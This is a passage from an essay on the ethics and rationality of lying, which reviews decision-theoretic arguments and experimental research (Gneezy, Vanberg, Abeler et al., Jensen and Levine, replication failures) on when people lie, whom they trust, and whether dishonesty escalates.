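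In that case an honest disposition gains him nothing at the interview, so Gauthier has no reason to call it rational, and the best plan by McClennen's standard is to lie. His answer is no evidence about her decision, and her decision doesn't depend on his decision procedure, so causal, evidential and functional decision theory agree. Yudkowsky and Soares say the three agree whenever an act causes everything that correlates with it, apart from the decision procedure itself. Harsanyi's utilitarian still counts the client's loss, so he tells the truth when the truth brings a total of 80 and the lie 30. But an act-utilitarian would do the same, and both would lie if benefits to outsiders raised the lie's total to 90.

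Christiano, in *Integrity for consequentialists*, regards such cases as very special. When a lie would gain little, honesty is better even if the client's trust depends only slightly on whether the adviser is a liar. For example, if a lie would add only 1 to a deal worth 40, honesty is better if being a liar would reduce the adviser's chance of getting the client's trust by more than about 2.4 per cent.

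However, some hearers, such as small children and people confused by illness, may believe whatever anyone tells them, so the speaker's character doesn't affect whether they believe him. If other people's choices don't depend on his choices either, these theories give him no more reason to tell such hearers the truth than the ordinary expected-utility calculation does. To have a further reason, he would have to care what happens to them or think it wrong to lie to someone who is relying on his word.

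## What experiments show about lying and trust

An adviser who gains nothing by being honest may still tell the truth because he cares about the client or thinks it wrong to lie to her. Experiments can show how often people do this. They can also test the earlier arguments' claims that people trust a speaker less if he decides by calculation when to lie, and that such a speaker tends to misjudge his own lies.

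### Whether people lie when it pays

In *Deception* (2005), the economist Uri Gneezy gave 225 students a chance to lie for money. Each of these senders saw two ways of dividing some money with a stranger, the receiver, who had to choose between them without knowing the amounts. The sender told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn the receiver more. The receiver never found out what the other option would have paid.

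Three groups of 75 senders faced different amounts. In a separate experiment, other students chose between the same divisions without having to tell anyone anything.

| Gain to the sender from lying | Loss to the receiver | Senders who lied | Students who took the same gain when they didn't have to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

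An egoist who expected the receiver to believe him would lie in every row. But nearly half of the senders gave up $10 rather than lie, and five in six gave up $1 when the lie would have cost the receiver $10. Some of them presumably just wanted to be fair, but fairness can't be the whole explanation, since many more students took the extra money when they could do so without lying.

The senders seem to have weighed their gain against the harm, as a calculating person would if he also disliked lying. *Information Asymmetry and Deception* discusses another reading, by Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. If that is right, the share of liars among people who want the selfish division should be the same in every row. Dividing the third column by the fourth gives 55, 40 and 58 per cent, and with samples this small, chance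 could explain the differences. So the results fit a mixture of people who treat honesty as a constraint and people who treat a lie like any other act about as well as they fit an account in which everyone would lie for a large enough gain.

Some of the senders who told the truth may also have been trying to deceive. Matthias Sutter repeated the experiment and asked senders what they expected the receiver to do. According to *Who never tells a lie?* (Vanberg, 2017), Sutter concluded that a significant fraction told the truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve them and pick the worse option.

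### Lies that help both people

If a lie would benefit both the speaker and the hearer, someone who refuses to tell it seems to dislike lying in itself. Erat and Gneezy tested this in *White Lies* (2012), a paper unrelated to Hallquist's essay of the same name. They told each of 102 senders that a die had landed on 2. The sender then told a receiver which number had come up, and the receiver picked a number from 1 to 6. Both got $20 if the receiver picked 2 and $30 if the receiver picked any other number. The receiver didn't know these payoffs, so a sender who expected to be believed could earn them both an extra $10 by lying. Even so, 35 per cent of senders told the truth.

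Vanberg repeated the experiment with 106 senders in Heidelberg and got almost the same result: 32 of them (30 per cent) told the truth. He also asked senders what they expected. Of the 32 who told the truth, 24 thought the receiver would not pick the number they sent, and 19 of those 24 said they had chosen their message to get the highest payoff. These 19 told the truth in the hope that it would mislead. After allowing for this, Vanberg estimates that between 6 and 16 per cent of senders may have had a pure aversion to lying. Senders were not paid for their answers, so the answers are only suggestive.

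Vanberg then designed two experiments in which senders could be more confident that receivers would follow their messages. In one, 36 students played in fixed pairs, and both members of a pair knew they would always earn the same amount. When a wrong guess would pay both players more, senders expected the receiver to follow the message in 67 of 72 cases. In the other experiment, no sender told the truth. Vanberg describes the two sets of results as essentially identical and finds no evidence of a pure aversion to lying.

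His explanation doesn't cover all the evidence. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* lists 13 studies of lies that benefit both sides, including Vanberg's, and ten of them found some aversion to telling such lies. In four of the ten, people reported die rolls to the experimenter. A true report there can't be meant to mislead a suspicious receiver, because the report determines the payment. So some people probably dislike lying even when it harms nobody, but they are a smaller group than the 35 per cent figure suggests. They aren't all absolutists either, since someone who won't lie for an extra $10 might still lie to save a life.

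### Private reports of a die roll

Most of the evidence comes from a simpler task, which Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi introduced in 2013. A person rolls a die in private, reports the number, and earns more for a higher one. Researchers can't tell whether a particular report is true, but they can compare a group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 270,616 reports by 44,390 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. On a scale where the highest report pays $1, an honest group would typically average 50 cents, and a group that always lied to earn the most would average $1. The actual average was 62 cents.

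Abeler and colleagues found eleven theories that fitted the main patterns in the 90 studies, and ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to choose between them. In one experiment, people drew from an urn in which either 10 or 60 per cent of the draws paid the higher amount. The share of people who lied was almost 30 percentage points higher when the figure was 60 per cent. A fixed cost of lying, like the k in the earlier lying-cost model, can't explain this difference on its own, because it would be the same for someone who drew the lower amount from either urn.

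This makes sense if people also want others to think them honest. If 30 per cent of people with a bad draw claim a good one, then in a group of 100 where only 10 have good draws, 27 others lie, and 73 per cent of the claims to a good draw are false. In a group of 100 where 60 have good draws, 12 others lie, and only 17 per cent of those claims are false, so a liar attracts much less suspicion.

Another experiment tested whether people lie because they think others do. The researchers changed people's beliefs about how many others would claim a good draw. Those beliefs shifted by more than 20 percentage points, with no detectable effect on what people reported. In a further experiment, a computer recorded the draws, so the experimenters could see afterwards who had lied. People overclaimed less, even though a double-blind procedure was meant to reassure them that lying would not count against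 them later.

Only two of the theories passed every test, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest. The wish to seem honest does not explain the results by itself, because people who cared about nothing else would often all make the same report, and no study found this.

This means the adviser may be most tempted to lie when nobody would suspect it. If he checks most of his figures, "I checked it" is an ordinary thing for him to say, so saying it falsely will hardly affect how honest he seems. A client might therefore have more reason to worry about a routine false answer than about a surprising one.

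Most of these experiments involved small sums, but Abeler and colleagues found much the same behaviour when the payoff rose 500-fold. However, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The truth about lies*, combined 565 experiments covering 44,050 choices, including sender-receiver games as well as private reports, and concluded that the size of the reward does affect dishonesty. They also found signs that journals had published an unrepresentative set of results. The stakes in both collections were far below the value of a career or a large contract.

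The setting may matter more. Several studies have found that people who cheat in the die task are also more likely to cheat outside the laboratory. But Leisge and colleagues (2025) found more cheating online than in person, which they attribute to anonymity and social distance. The die task also leaves out most of what makes the adviser's case difficult. Nobody has hired the person who rolls the die, and usually nobody will act on the report or lose by it. (In almost a dozen of the 90 studies the money did come from another participant, and people behaved very similarly.)

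The results show that economists were wrong to assume that people always lie when it pays. They don't show whether it is rational to lie in those cases or to refuse. Smart would presumably say that someone who turns down a lie that benefits both players is worshipping a rule, even if many people refuse. If expected utility theory lets people choose their own ends, neither people who dislike lying nor the students who lied are irrational.

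### Whether people trust a speaker who checks first

The essay that compared two surgeons, Andrew and Bob, left open the empirical question of whether people trust someone less if he avoids wrongdoing only because of its results. In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues tested a similar idea with five main and ten supplementary experiments. They compared speakers who first find out whether the truth will help or harm the hearer with speakers who tell the truth without finding out, which they call unconditional honesty.

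In one experiment, 240 participants learned about a speaker who had flipped a coin and had to report how it landed. One report would give a partner $1 and the other would cost the partner $1, but the speaker didn't know which was which. Some participants learned that the speaker had reported the result truthfully without looking at the amounts. The others learned that the speaker had asked to see the amounts first, but they weren't told what the speaker then reported.

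The participants next guessed how much money was in a jar, with advice from the same speaker, who knew the answer. Those advised by the unconditionally honest speaker moved, on average, 68 per cent of the way from their first guess to the advice. The others, who had no evidence that their speaker had ever lied, moved 52 per cent of the way. In a separate question, the first group also rated their speaker as more trustworthy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

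In this and three other experiments, participants rated how moral the speaker was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants judged | Participants | Told the truth without checking | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin report | 240 | 4.37 | 4.06 |
| The coin report, when the speaker saw the amounts unless he declined to | 450 | 5.48 | 4.68 |
| Feedback to a colleague | 448 | 6.00 | 4.89 |
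| The coin report, with $5 to gain or $2 to lose | 418 | 5.41 | 4.69 |
| The same, when a speaker who checked had committed himself to helping | 352 | 5.34 | 5.34 |

In the feedback experiment, participants also preferred the unconditionally honest speaker as a friend, coworker, manager and leader, and were more willing to ask for that speaker's advice.

The difference disappeared in the last row's condition, where a speaker who wanted to base his report on the amounts had to decide beforehand what to do in each case. He always chose to report whichever side of the coin gave his partner $5, even if that meant lying. Participants rated him as highly as a speaker who was always truthful, and thought him less likely to tell harmful lies. More people in this condition failed the comprehension questions and had to leave, so those who remained may have been unusually attentive. Across 13 of the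 experiments, unconditionally honest speakers scored about half a standard deviation higher when checking could lead to a harmful lie, but there was no clear difference when it couldn't.

So the participants seem to worry about where calculation might lead, rather than object to calculation itself. A speaker can reassure them by making it clear which lies he would tell. This fits the argument for a predictable policy better than it fits Kant's view that even asking about exceptions is a mark of a liar. But the adviser would struggle to give the same reassurance. In the experiment, a computer carried out the speaker's plan, whereas a client would have to take the adviser's word that he lies only for her benefit.

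### Approving of a lie and distrusting the liar

Emma Levine, who co-wrote the paper, had found in earlier work that people approve of many lies. Jensen and colleagues summarise one of her studies, in which she varied whether the truth would hurt the hearer immediately and whether the hearer could use it. When the truth would hurt and was of no use, 66.7 per cent of observers thought it more ethical to lie. In the other three combinations, between 81 and 94 per cent thought it more ethical to tell the truth. People also tend to accept lies to someone who has dementia or is in shock or grieving, and lies about mistakes that can no longer be corrected.

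In a 2014 experiment, Levine and Maurice Schweitzer had people judge speakers who could earn $2 and leave a partner with nothing, or earn $1.75 and give the partner $1. On a 7-point scale, speakers who lied and helped the partner scored 4.80, those who told the truth and left the partner with nothing scored 4.31, and those who lied and left the partner with nothing scored 3.16. People judged unhelpful lies much more harshly than unhelpful truths, which may be why they prefer a speaker who never lies to one who would tell both helpful and unhelpful lies.

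Another experiment by Jensen and colleagues tests both attitudes in a single case. An employee who is about to give an important presentation asks a colleague how she looks in an ill-fitting suit. The 199 participants were in two groups. One group judged what the colleague should say if she could change the suit and what he should say if she couldn't, and 44 per cent gave different answers. The other group didn't know whether she could change. Only 29 per cent of that group thought the colleague should find out before answering, while 58 per cent thought he should simply tell her the truth.

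People's approval of a lie often depends on facts that the speaker can get wrong. For example, a colleague may lie to a woman about her suit, thinking it is too late for her to change, when she has another suit in the car. So an adviser who tries to tell the lies people approve of, hoping that nobody notices how he chooses them, may misjudge which lies those are.

The participants may also have been too suspicious. In the second experiment in the table, they put the chance that a speaker who had checked would tell a harmful lie at about 25 per cent. When real speakers played the same game, 78 learned that the truth would help their partner, and only 1 of them lied. But these speakers could gain nothing by a harmful lie, so the result is weak evidence of how an adviser would behave when lying could save him an afternoon's work. In two of the supplementary experiments, some speakers checked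 what they would personally lose by being honest, as the adviser does. Participants rated them lower than speakers who didn't check.

A client also can't usually see whether her adviser has calculated, so she has to judge his character, which helps her only if honesty is a fairly stable trait. Isabel Thielmann and her colleagues tested this by measuring the honesty of 1,916 people three times over up to three years. According to the University of Marburg's *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations* (2024), they varied both the task and the reward, which was either money or a chance to avoid tedious work. Boing Boing's *Study shows cheaters gonna cheat* (2025) reports that they found notable consistency. So the client probably has a stable trait to detect, though the study doesn't show that she can detect it from the adviser's manner in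 an interview.

People may also judge honesty by the wrong signs. Jensen and colleagues describe experiments by Elizabeth Huppert and others in which people were more willing to trust and vote for speakers who said that lying is never acceptable than for those who said it sometimes is, even when both had lied. If clients respond this way, an adviser can gain some of their trust by claiming to follow a strict rule, whether or not he follows it. He might gain less by following Yudkowsky's code, which requires him to be honest about when he would lie.

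### Whether one lie leads to another

In his longer table, the adviser put the damage a lie would do to his habit of truthfulness at 2, but this was a guess.

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, tested whether dishonesty grows with repetition. Their 55 participants saw pictures of jars of pennies and advised a partner on how much money each jar held. The partner, who was really working with the researchers, supposedly thought that accurate estimates would earn them both more. In fact, exaggeration sometimes paid the participant at the partner's expense, sometimes both of them, and sometimes only the partner. The researchers measured dishonesty by comparing this advice with the participant's advice on the same jars when exaggerating benefited neither of them.

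Over 60 rounds, participants exaggerated more and more when they gained by it, even if the partner gained too, but not when only the partner gained. A second experiment with 25 people had a similar result. The participants got no feedback, so they can't have learned that bigger lies worked better. Brain scans of 25 people showed that activity in a region associated with emotion, mainly the amygdala, fell as the lies continued. Larger falls predicted larger increases in dishonesty on the next round. The researchers suggest that people feel less bad about lying as they get used to it.

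The evidence from the scans is preliminary. In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, the neuroscientist Tom Johnstone, who did not take part in the research, calls the idea intriguing but says the results need to be replicated in a larger sample.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether dishonesty grows with repetition. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports a slight fall in dishonesty over time, though only in an exploratory analysis. Participants in that experiment were paid for every correct round, whereas Garrett and colleagues paid theirs for one round chosen at random. The paper suggests that its participants may have got used to the rewards as well as to the lying. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* describes four experiments from Amsterdam in which people were more likely to commit serious corruption when the chance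 came suddenly than when they had already given in to smaller temptations. By contrast, Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, found in six experiments that people who repeatedly broke the rules could begin to break them continuously.

Repetition probably makes some selfish lies easier, but the adviser can't use these experiments to work out how much weight to give habit in his calculation, because they cover many small lies within a single session and he tells a few larger ones over several years. The Amsterdam results also suggest that a record of honesty in small decisions may not keep him from lying when a large temptation arrives suddenly. This is similar to Sobel's warning about informants who are honest until the stakes are high.

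### Why this research needs caution

A well-known 2012 paper claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, rather than at the bottom. The same researchers reported in 2020 that they could not replicate the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after others showed that its field experiment on car insurance contained fabricated data. So the paper gives no support to the idea that a well-timed reminder makes people honest. Dan Ariely, who supplied the insurance data and denies fabricating them, also co-wrote the 2016 brain study and the 2025 experiments on repeated dishonesty. This is not evidence against either study, but it makes replications by other teams more valuable.

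An influential theory of how people misjudge their own dishonesty has also lost some support. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Ariely proposed in 2008 that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. In their first experiment, among people who had a chance to cheat, those who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average than those who had recalled books they read at school. The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* combined 25 new attempts with a total of 5,786 people. In its main analysis, those who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles than those who recalled books, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

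The theory might be true even if this reminder doesn't work. *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* describes brain-imaging studies of how people can cheat and still see themselves as honest. But such studies provide little evidence about whether a person's estimate of a lie's consequences is too favourable.

*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven large preregistered studies, which found that a written promise to be honest may reduce dishonesty slightly. The paper warns that effects in this field are probably smaller than earlier papers suggested.

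### Whether people misjudge what a lie will do

The most direct evidence of misjudgement concerns kind lies. Jensen and colleagues cite several studies in which people who had to give feedback overestimated the harm the truth would do and underestimated its benefits. In one of them, Levine and Taya Cohen (2018) found that people who focused on being honest for a few days enjoyed it more, and damaged their relationships less, than others expected.

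If this is typical, people who lie to spare someone's feelings will tell too many such lies, even if they want only to be kind. Their errors favour lying from the start, unlike the balanced errors in the earlier selection example. These errors may not be selfish, although lying also spares the speaker an awkward conversation.

These studies don't show whether the adviser was right to put his chance of discovery at 0.05. In most of the experiments on selfish lies, researchers made it impossible to catch an individual liar so that people would feel free to lie. Those experiments can't show whether people underestimate the risk of being caught. To test that, researchers would have to ask people how likely each of their real lies was to come out, and then find out which ones did. The second step would be difficult because some of the people they had lied to would have noticed and said nothing.
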